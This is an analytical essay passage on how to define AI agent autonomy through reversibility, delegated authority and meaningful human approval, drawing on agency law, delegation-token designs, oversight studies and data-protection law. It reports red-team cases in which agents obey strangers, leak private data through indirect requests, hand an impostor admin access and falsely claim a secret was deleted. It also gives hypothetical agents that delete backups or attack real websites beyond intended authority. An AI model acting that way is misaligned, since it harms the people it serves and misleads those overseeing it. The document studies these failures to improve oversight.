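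### How reversible steps add up

Suppose the cloud-bill agent finds three copies of the company's accounts and deletes them one at a time. The first two deletions are reversible, because the agent could restore the file from a remaining copy. The third is irreversible, although the command is the same. Someone who assessed each deletion separately would have passed the first two as harmless, even though they left the company with only one copy.

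The same thing can happen even when each step can be undone. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 small changes over a month, and the company can undo each one for seven days. On the eighth day the earliest changes become permanent, even if the agent does nothing that day. Even with no deadline, if each undo works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all 1,000 work is $0.999^{1000}$, about 37%. If each undo takes a person one minute, undoing everything takes almost 17 hours, so the company may decide to leave the changes in place.

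Most existing measures miss this. Kang and colleagues score a sequence by its weakest step, so a thousand steps that each score 0.9 get the same 0.9 as a single one. Zhai and colleagues take the number of steps into account. If $\rho$ is the share of an agent's tools that either change nothing or have an exact undo, they expect at least $(1 - \rho)n$ actions that can't be exactly undone in a run of $n$ actions. For the 1,300 tool calls in the cloud-bill example and a $\rho$ of 0.99, the formula gives 13 such actions. However, $\rho$ counts tools and not calls, so the formula holds only if the agent doesn't favour its reversible tools. And when $\rho$ is 1, the formula gives zero, however long the run.

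*NaSh* partly addresses the problem of deadlines. It proposes that a service that calls others pass back the earliest of their undo deadlines. An agent could do the same for a whole run by tracking the earliest undo deadline among its unreviewed changes and asking for a review before then.

Steps that change nothing on their own can also cause a leak when combined. For example, an agent that reads a confidential file and then opens a web page may leak the file through the web address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that treats any call capable of sending data out as irreversible once the agent has read something, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed it on recorded runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. The guard would have stopped all 29 for approval, while a rule that only separated reading from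 writing would have stopped 18. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. All 11 extra catches came from treating web requests as a possible leak, which suggests that the order of an agent's actions can matter as much as the class of each one.

### The action and the division of control

Safin and Balta raise the most serious objection to defining autonomy by reversibility. They argue that reversibility is a property of the actions available to an agent and depends on its tools and on how hard the actions are to undo in practice, whereas autonomy concerns who has to approve them. If the manager had studied the backup on Thursday morning, understood what it held, and ordered the agent to delete it, the deletion would have been just as irreversible, but hardly anyone would say that the agent had acted on its own.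 Conversely, an agent that spent a month alone editing files under version control would barely count as autonomous under the reversibility definition.

The objection shows that reversibility does not define autonomy. A regulator can reply that autonomy was never the only concern, and that the relevant measure is autonomy multiplied by irreversible loss. Let $A$ be 1 if no informed human decision covered an action and 0 if one did, and let $I$ be the loss that nobody can restore. If rebuilding the accounts would cost $40,000, the deletion the manager ordered scores 0 × 40,000 = 0, the month of file edits scores 1 × 0 = 0, and Thursday's actual deletion scores 1 × 40,000 = 40,000.

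That product is sensible to regulate, but it measures exposure to harm rather than autonomy. Calculating it still requires $A$, which we can't determine from reversibility. Safin and Balta would probably accept this reply, since they already want an agent's reach to narrow as its autonomy grows.

In the cloud-bill example, how reversible the deletion was depends on facts outside the agent. If the original data were intact, the company could make a new backup and would have lost only the older snapshot. If the backup was the only copy, the command destroyed the accounts, and the last moment to intervene usefully was just before 03:00 on Thursday. Wednesday's click came early enough to save the backup, but it was only a nominal intervention.

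## Defining autonomy by the authority an agent has been given

Under a definition based on delegated authority, an agent is autonomous to the extent that people have permitted it to act without checking back with them. The permission covers particular actions, resources and people, for a particular time. For example, someone could have decided on Monday, before the cloud-bill agent had done anything, whether it was allowed to delete a backup.

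*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that keep cloud services running, takes this view in a section headed "Autonomy Is an Authority Property". It grades each system by the strongest action the system takes without a new human decision. A program that chooses its own diagnostic queries but can't change anything ranks below a simple controller that may restart a server on its own. Using a larger model or more agents doesn't raise the grade.

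The case for this definition is mostly practical. People set an agent's authority, so they can reduce it if they find it too broad. They can also write it down for an auditor to read before the run, whereas the time since the last human intervention is unknown until the agent acts. Unlike a limit on task length, this record doesn't become obsolete when models improve. Courts also have long experience of deciding what one person may do in another's name.

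### Actual authority, apparent authority and subagents

Agency law covers people who act for others, such as an employee who orders stock or a broker who sells shares. The person they act for is called the principal. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses this law to analyse AI agents and identifies three problems that carry over: the agent knows things the principal doesn't, the limits of its authority may be unclear, and it may not be loyal.

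The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the standard American summary of agency law, defines actual authority as authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. This includes authority to take steps the job requires even if nobody spelled them out, which lawyers often call implied authority. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider believes. If a company's conduct leads a supplier reasonably to believe that a buyer may place orders, the company must honour an order even if it had privately told the buyer not to place it.

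The agent probably had apparent authority, but not actual authority, for Thursday's deletion. A human assistant told to cut the bill and allowed to change servers could reasonably have shut down an idle one, but would probably have asked before permanently deleting a backup. The cloud provider, however, received a valid command from an account the company had set up, and could reasonably treat it as the company's own. The company would then have to bear the loss, although nobody there had wanted the deletion.

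Agency law does not apply to the software itself. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so a program can be neither principal nor agent. The law's concepts can still be borrowed. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed, so a court applying it to software would have to ask instead what a competent person would have understood from the same instructions. Apparent authority needs less adjustment because it depends on the principal's conduct and the outsider's belief.

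Courts can reach a similar result without agency law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong fare information that its website chatbot gave a customer. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

Agency law fits subagents less well. Under the *Restatement*, an agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. A software parent agent has no money and can't be sued, so responsibility for a subagent's mistake has to pass to a person or company further up the chain. Agency law doesn't settle whether that should be the agent's user, its operator or its developer.

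*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares implied authority with value alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want even when the instructions are incomplete. It finds that lawyers and computer scientists have both developed ways to handle incomplete instructions, but that computer scientists have neglected loyalty and the interests of third parties. Suppose a shopping agent steers its user towards shops that pay the agent's developer a commission. Every purchase may be within the user's budget and permissions, but a human agent who did this without telling the principal would breach a duty of loyalty that a list of permissions does not capture.

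Kolt also doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents will work on software that makes many decisions very fast, for reasons people can't interpret. According to *Agents of Chaos*, Kolt would add technical measures, including agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and logs. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, notes that employees often hold back from things they are formally allowed to do because they fear for their job or reputation, or feel a professional duty. Some workplace controls have a software equivalent. For example, a company can require independent approval where it would once have split a task between two employees. But an agent has no career to lose, so its written limits have to be tighter than a trusted employee's.

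### Scopes, spending limits and expiry

Most websites already have a way to delegate authority to software. When someone lets a calendar app read their flight bookings, the two services typically use a protocol called OAuth 2.0. The person consents once, and the app receives a token, a digital pass that defines what the app may do. The app can keep using the token after the person goes offline.

*AI Identity* (2026) argues that agents break two assumptions of the OAuth protocol, namely that a person is present to give consent and that one program deals with one service. An agent may act long after anyone was present and may call several services in a row. Companies that use OAuth unmodified tend to either let the agent reuse the person's token or give it a broad, permanent key. In both cases, it is hard to tell afterwards who did what.

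*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that name both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that holds it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed design with three linked tokens. The first identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. The third is a delegation token, which the user signs and which refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do and when the permission expires, and can specify where a service should check whether the user has revoked it. The service verifies all this before giving the agent access.

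Spending limits show why the service should do the checking. South and colleagues propose that the booking service store the user's credit card and enforce the limit, so that an agent that misunderstood the budget or was tricked still could not exceed it. If the user instead pasted the card number into the agent's instructions and asked it to stay within a budget, the limit would be only as reliable as the model.

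South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks ("draft a financial report") from limits on resources (which files, accounts and tools the agent may use). Ordinary software can enforce resource limits exactly, because someone can list the resources. Tasks are easier to describe in plain language, but phrases like "sensitive data" mean different things in different contexts. South and colleagues therefore propose that a language model translate the user's plain-language wishes into formal resource rules, which the user checks and approves. This is a sensible compromise, but an instruction like "Cut the bill without losing anything we need" can't be turned into a list of resources until somebody has worked out what the company needs.

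When an agent passes work on, its authority should not grow on the way. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, requires that the permissions delegated at each step are "never greater than those held by the delegator". It also recommends time limits, allows a cap on the length of the chain, and calls for a reliable way to revoke authority. If $P$ is the parent's set of permissions and $C_i$ is the set held by subagent $i$, the rule is

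$$C_i \subseteq P$$

This works for permissions but not for money. If a parent may spend \$300 and gives each of three subagents a limit of \$300, none of them has more than the parent, yet together they can spend \$900. For a parent with a budget $B$ and subagents with budgets $b_i$, a company also needs

$$\sum_i b_i \le B$$

with anything the parent spends itself deducted from $B$ first.

### The three subagents in the cloud-bill example

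Suppose the company had turned Monday's approval into a formal grant. The grant lets the agent read bills, list stored files, stop and resize servers, and spend up to \$300 on temporary ones. The agent may also start subagents, but they may not start their own. These permissions expire on Friday at 17:00. On Tuesday the agent divides the work.

| Subagent | Task | Authority it receives |
|---|---|---|
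| Billing | Find the largest costs | Read bills |
| Servers | Stop or shrink idle servers | Stop and resize servers; spend up to \$300 |
| Storage | Look for files nobody uses | List stored files |

At 03:00 on Thursday the storage subagent asks to delete the backup. Neither the subagent nor its parent agent has permission to delete stored data, so the cloud provider refuses the request, however good the subagent's reasons seem. The subagent can only report that the backup looks surplus, and the manager can decide in the morning whether to delete it.

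But suppose that on Monday someone had given the agent the provider's ready-made administrator role because it was quicker than writing a grant. That role includes permission to delete storage. The parent passes it to all three subagents, so each has the same authority as the parent. The tokens are valid and unexpired, and the deletion goes through. The rule that a subagent can't have more authority than its parent doesn't prevent this, because the parent's own grant was too broad.

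Somebody also has to keep the formal grant of authority narrow. An agent that is repeatedly denied permission is annoying, and the easiest fix is to add permissions one at a time until the denials stop.

### Levels of authority

Several recent schemes sort authority into levels. Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil use two scales, one for what an agent can do (C1 to C5) and one for what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5). At A1 a person runs the agent for each small task. At A2 the agent only advises. At A3 it acts under supervision, with a safeguard such as approval or a way to reverse the action. At A4 people set goals and limits but don't approve individual actions, and at A5 they set only policies.

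A company using the scheme first assesses the agent's capability, which sets the highest level the company could allow. It then checks whether the risk at that level is acceptable and, if not, moves down a level and checks again. An application that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that the company held one level below their capability. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could have run at A4, but unsupervised repairs might corrupt other systems that use the data, so the company chose A3. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It was capable of A3 but only gives advice, because wrongly sized equipment is hard to remove once it has been installed down a well.

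Zheng and colleagues rated each subagent in the data-repair system only C3, but they rated the combined system C4 because the subagents together could plan and carry out a whole repair. The cloud-bill agent also needs to be rated as a whole, because a billing subagent and a storage subagent that each seem harmless may together be able to find an expensive backup and delete it.

Shajari's scheme, published in November 2026, applies only to AI agents that trade on financial markets and has levels A0 to A4. The labels overlap with those of Zheng and colleagues but mean different things.

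| What the agent may do | Zheng and colleagues | Shajari | *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise while a person acts | A2 | A1 | L1 |
| Act with approval or under supervision | A3 | A2 | L3 |
| Act alone within set limits | A4 | A3 | L4, for reversible actions |
| Go further | A5: act under policies alone | A4: also delegate to other agents | No such level |

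An "A3" agent has a supervisor under one scheme but trades on its own under the other. A contract or regulation that cited a level without naming the scheme could therefore permit what its drafters meant to prevent.

In Shajari's scheme the level is only one entry in an agent's authority. A sample profile lets an agent trade three named shares, with orders of up to \$30,000 and human approval above \$20,000. The agent may delegate one level down, and only to agents that execute trades. These limits form a ceiling that a person declares. The authority the agent has at any moment may be lower than the ceiling but never higher:

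$$A_{\text{current}} \preceq A_{\text{declared}}$$

An agent's current authority depends on whether the evidence that justified it still applies. Suppose tests showed that a trading agent was reliable in calm markets. If the market becomes volatile, those results are still true but much less relevant, so the system might lower the agent's order limit or require approval for each trade. Each change in authority gets a new version number. If an order approved under version 41 is still queued when version 42 takes effect, the system rejects it, and the agent has to request permission again.

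This could help with permissions that go stale. The company could allow the cloud-bill agent to delete a backup only while there is evidence of a second copy. When a disk fails on Wednesday and destroys the second copy, the permission lapses without anyone editing it. However, someone has to think of that condition in advance, and the monitoring has to detect the failure before 03:00 on Thursday. Shajari's results don't show how well either would work in practice, because they come from 73 software tests of a trading prototype Shajari built, with a simulated broker and the relevant changes fed in by hand.

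*AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, requires a deployment to have evidence that the agent can do the job, a responsible person who accepts the remaining risk, and permission under the law, contracts and company policy. Having one of these doesn't establish the others. A project team doesn't authorise an agent by writing down everything it wants the agent to do, and a higher level never entitles an agent to expand its own privileges.

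### Granted, intended and effective authority

The weak point of this definition is that "authority" can mean three things. Granted authority is what the permission settings allow. Intended authority is what the person who set them had in mind. Effective authority, as the term is used here, is what the agent can actually get done, including through the trust of people and systems that take its word. (Shajari uses the same phrase for the part of the declared ceiling that current evidence supports.)

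South and colleagues give a hypothetical medical example. A physician wants an AI agent only to help with a recommendation, but the agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal treats it as a physician and gives it access to all the records. The agent can't process video, so it ignores a specialist's recorded assessment and produces a diagnosis from the text alone, with a standard caveat that everyone overlooks.

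*Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested what happens when hardly anything enforces the owner's intentions. Shapira and colleagues set up six agents, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, a virtual machine, an email account and access to a chat server shared with other people. The agents could run any command and edit their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them and tried to make them fail. The study describes eleven cases that exposed problems and five in which the agents resisted.

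The agents carried out most requests that didn't look obviously harmful, even from non-owners, who had no authority over them. One handed over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the person asking. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed it when asked for the full email that contained it. A non-owner who wanted a secret email deleted persuaded an agent to reset its owner's mail setup. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still on the mail provider's website.

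The agents also had trouble identifying their owner. When a researcher took the owner's display name in a channel where an agent had become suspicious, the agent checked the account number and refused to cooperate. The same trick worked in a new private channel, where the agent deleted its memory files and gave the impostor administrative access. Shapira and colleagues argue that better engineering can only partly solve this. A language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, so it can't reliably verify who is entitled to give it orders.

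Some attempts failed. One agent refused to forge the sender of an email, even though the request was presented several times as a harmless exercise. Another declined to alter stored emails directly, although it had technical access to them.

The study shows that telling an agent who its owner is, without enforcing it, may have little effect on whom the agent obeys. The researchers looked for examples of failure and did not measure how often failures occur. They also gave the agents far more access than a cautious company would, so the study doesn't show how a well-restricted agent would behave.

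Tighter permissions would have prevented some of these failures. An agent without unrestricted access to its machine couldn't have wiped its mail setup. But an email assistant has to read and send email, so a token with only those two permissions would still have allowed the disclosures. The owner would also have needed to limit who could receive the messages or who could ask for them.

The study also shows a flaw in defining autonomy by the last human input. Most of what these agents did followed a message from a human. If a stranger asks for someone's emails and the agent sends them within a minute, the last human input is less than a minute old, so the agent hardly counts as autonomous under this definition. A definition based on authority works better here because it depends on whether the person giving the instruction was entitled to give it. Any version of the last-intervention definition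 should include that condition.

An agent can exceed its intended authority without a stranger's encouragement. Suppose a team tests an agent's hacking skills on a practice network and leaves the agent's internet access on. If the agent attacks a real company's website to achieve the test's goal, it uses only the access the testers gave it, but they never meant it to touch that website.

### Equal authority, unequal supervision

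Even if a company could make granted, intended and effective authority match perfectly, the authority definition would face a more basic objection, which is that it ignores when a person last made a decision about the agent's work. Suppose two companies give identical agents the same limits, expiry date and permissions, including permission to delete backups. In one company, the manager reads every proposed change and stops the ones that look wrong. In the other, the manager approves the plan on Monday and goes on holiday. Both agents delete a backup on Thursday. The authority definition counts them as equally autonomous, even though one manager had considered the deletion a minute earlier and the other had made no decision about the agent's work for almost three days.

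A defender of this definition could reply that the grant of authority should include how the agent is supervised. The cloud-operations survey does this by counting only what a system does without a new human decision, and *AI-GRACE* does it by defining its bounded autonomous level as acting "without individual approval". Shajari lists an agent's autonomy level and approval requirements separately from its permitted actions, so an agent may be allowed to place orders but still need approval for each one.

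The reply helps if software enforces the approvals, but it concedes much of the point. If authority levels depend on when a new human decision is needed, then human intervention is the measure of autonomy, while the list of permissions measures something else. Lassiter and Bent follow the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, in describing autonomy as the ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance. An agent with almost no authority can still have that ability.

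A grant can also state only the supervision a company requires, not the supervision that takes place. If both companies' rules required a daily review, their documents would be identical even while one manager was at the beach and missing the reviews. In the cloud-bill example, a complete record of the agent's permissions would show whether the subagent was allowed to delete the backup, but not whether the manager read the message before clicking "continue" on Wednesday.

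## Whether an approval is a human decision

A log of the cloud-bill example would record the manager's click on Wednesday but not whether anyone had read the message. If the click counts as an intervention, the agent had been acting alone for 17 hours when it deleted the backup; if not, it had been acting alone for more than 65. The last-intervention definition therefore needs a way to distinguish a decision from a mere click. The UN group on autonomous weapons dropped its clause on nominal input, but data-protection law has had to make the same distinction for years, and there is now considerable evidence on how people respond to approval prompts.

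### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study used records from late 2025 and early 2026. The records covered whole Claude Code sessions and a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls by agents customers had built on Anthropic's models.

Anthropic measured how long turns lasted in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile (the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell slightly. The rise was smooth, whereas Anthropic would have expected a jump at each model release if better models were the only cause. The company therefore thinks that growing trust, more ambitious tasks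 and product improvements also contributed.

Turn duration matches the last-input reading, because it restarts each time a person types something. On that reading, most work in Claude Code has a gap of under a minute. But the figures cover only interactive sessions, so they leave out agents scheduled to run hourly, like the one in the cloud-bill example. A short turn also doesn't show that the user looked at the agent's work before typing again.

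Experienced users let the agent do more without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which no action waits for a human, in about 20% of sessions. People with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that these users "don't intervene much more often".

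Anthropic's reading is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Harder tasks need more correction, as the company notes, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions can therefore accompany better work, at least when the users are experts.

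Anthropic found some human involvement in 73% of tool calls by customers' agents. The figure was 87% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of actions irreversible. At that rate, about ten of the cloud-bill agent's 1,300 tool calls would be irreversible.

The figures for human involvement are probably too high. Claude labeled each call by reading its context, because privacy limits kept staff from inspecting the underlying data. In Anthropic's checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Many transcripts contain text written by people who aren't directing the agent. If an agent moderates online comments, for instance, every call includes a commenter's message. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as an upper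 bound. They could also miss some involvement, since a customer's staff may review the agent's output somewhere Anthropic can't see.

Even perfect labels of this kind would show only that a person took part. The data also come from one company's models and mix real use with safety tests. They count calls instead of agents, so agents that make many calls count for more. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the results. Anthropic expects supervision to develop more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

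### What people do with permission prompts

The February figures date from when Claude Code still asked for approval of every action by default. That August, Anthropic explained why it changed the default in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Sixty-two percent had at some point switched the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

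An approval rate of 97% is consistent with careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they were willing to say no, though they may have rejected some plans only because they preferred another approach.

Anthropic also tested whether people approve permission prompts carefully or by reflex. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

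The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace human approval with a classifier. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse as the session went on. In a log, the sixtieth approval of an afternoon looks the same as the first, although it is much weaker evidence that somebody made a decision.

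Poorly designed prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt displayed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows anything the script contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often review works.

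### What reviewers catch and miss

An approval is evidence about an action only if the reviewer approves sound requests more often than bad ones. One can express this as a ratio:

$$r = \frac{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{sound request})}{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{bad request})}$$

Multiplying the odds that a request is sound by $r$ gives the odds that it is sound after the reviewer approves it. A reviewer who approves everything has an $r$ of 1, so their approval carries no information. Two recent experiments provide both rates needed to calculate $r$, the approval rate for sound requests and the approval rate for unsound ones, and Anthropic's provides an upper bound.

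| Task and type of approval | Sound requests approved | Bad requests approved | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work, ordinary prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.7 |
| Office work, exact details of the action | 90.0% | 43.3% | 2.1 |
| Office work, user's instructions and full log | 87.5% | 32.5% | 2.7 |
| Office work, log organised around the consequence | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3.6 |
| Everyday errands, every action approved separately | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.3 |
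| Coding, one dangerous command | Not reported | 86.4% | At most 1.2 |

The office-work rows come from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can find the violation only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

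If one request in ten were bad, about one approved request in 16 would still be bad with the ordinary prompt, and about one in 33 with the best display. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, but decisions took longer, with the median rising from 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt to 33 with the best display. Organising the log around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference from a plain log could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with both displays. They also had more reason to be suspicious than people at work, because half the requests in the experiment were bad, which is rare in practice.

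The errands row comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who decided on actions one at a time approved these seven 40% of the time and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

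Some of those approvals were probably real decisions. In this group, 88% of people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. A person who knowingly accepts an extra step has widened the task. The approval rate for the other six actions was 32%. These included permanently deleting an old work timesheet and posting publicly that the user was away.

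Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group stopped less overreach than the people who approved each action, by an estimated 20 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 32). The comparison is imperfect because people's own rules determined which requests they saw, and Yan recruited extra people for this group after random assignment had ended. Participants felt equally in control whichever system they used. Those who set standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and on the last-input reading all 133 would have a gap of almost zero.

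Approving a request to act and checking finished work are different jobs, but people have trouble with both. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent and six small tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The programmers knew the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, test it or question the agent for as long as they liked. They missed 43 of 71 defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

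The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. They were not typing for 62% of the time on the successful tasks, compared with 43% on the others. A company that used keystrokes or messages as evidence of supervision could therefore rate less effective supervision more highly. Programmers who were more skilled in the programming language tended to do better, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

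A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small, but if the pattern holds, it is a problem for long runs, in which an agent may do hundreds of things correctly before the one that matters.

Better review tools and better AI may not make human review more reliable. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors when they read lists of an agent's steps, and a redesigned display raised their confidence most when they were wrong. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes earlier research in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when given higher-quality AI recommendations, an effect known as "falling asleep at the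 wheel".

People don't defer to every machine, however. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in the courts, reports that judges in one trial departed from a risk-assessment tool in 30% of cases. In a laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's. A judge takes one case at a time, knows the field and must reach a decision anyway, whereas a programmer answering approval prompts mostly wants to get back to work.

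The research on judges also shows that a real decision can be a bad one. In one sentencing study, race was among the factors that predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice. The ratio $r$ measures how well people judge, and a careful reviewer can still have a low $r$ if the prompt hides what matters. The last-intervention definition depends more on what the person thought they were approving. Someone who agrees to send "report.csv" to an auditor without knowing that it contains raw invoices has made a decision, but it doesn't cover sending the invoices.

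### "Solely automated" decisions in EU law

A similar problem arises in European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about a person that are based "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. If "solely" is read literally, a company could escape the restriction by having an employee click "confirm" on each decision.

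The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a related arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA scored how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a bank then decided whether to lend. The dispute was over whether the score counted as a decision, given that the bank had the final say. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, or that refusing credit was the sort of decision Article 22 covers.

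The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", a passage that Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* identifies as especially important to the judgment. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected without having to object first, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

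Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement at the bank made no difference, because the humans nearly always followed the score. That goes slightly further than the judgment, which concerned what happened after poor scores and did not set a general test for human reviewers. Still, the ruling is hard to reconcile with the last-input reading, because the court treated the score as the decision even though the last human input came after the machine had produced it.

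Regulators who look at outcomes can count how often a reviewer departs from a recommendation without needing to know what the reviewer was thinking. But a low count is hard to interpret, as is the 97% approval rate in Claude Code. A diligent reviewer of an excellent system will rarely disagree with it, and will look the same in the records as someone who never reads anything. An auditor can tell them apart by inserting an occasional bad request, as Anthropic did, and seeing whether the reviewer refuses.

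### Human involvement in the UK and California

Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, and ministers may make regulations on whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case. The provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. As Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains, they also made automated decisions easier to take by replacing a general ban that had exceptions with a general permission that has safeguards.

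The Act does not define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, proposed criteria in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the reviewer should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because the designer's work ends before there is a particular decision to influence. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* adds that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the standard of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

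The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process includes no opportunity for a human to "accept, reject or influence the decision", so even an unused opportunity means the decision is not entirely automated. This test is close to the last-chance reading, while the one for most organisations is close to the last-decision reading.

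California's privacy agency has issued regulations that specify what a human reviewer must do. They took effect on 1 January 2026, with later deadlines for some duties, according to Hooper Lundy (2025). They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in matters such as access to essential services. According to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA approves regulations on automated decisionmaking technology*, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output without human involvement. The National Law Review explains that a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

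An earlier draft of the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules also covered technology whose output was only "a key factor" in a human's decision, a standard similar to the EU court's "draws strongly". Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that the agency narrowed the rules after businesses objected that they might apply to spreadsheets.

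| Rule | Knowledge | Time | Power to change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Not part of the ruling | Not part of the ruling | Formal power isn't enough if the lender draws strongly on the score |
| UK general test, with the draft guidance | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Involvement before the decision takes effect | Authority to change the outcome |
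| UK intelligence services | None | An opportunity within the decision-making process | A chance to accept, reject or influence |
| California | How to interpret and use the output | Enough to review and analyse, with no set minimum | Authority to make or change the decision |

These laws protect people from decisions about them, so none would apply to the deletion of a company's backup, but their tests are easy to apply to it. Wednesday's click fails California's test because the manager analysed nothing, despite knowing the business and having the authority to stop the agent. It also fails the British general test. The intelligence-services test is the only one it might pass, and only if the manager could have learned about the deletion in time.

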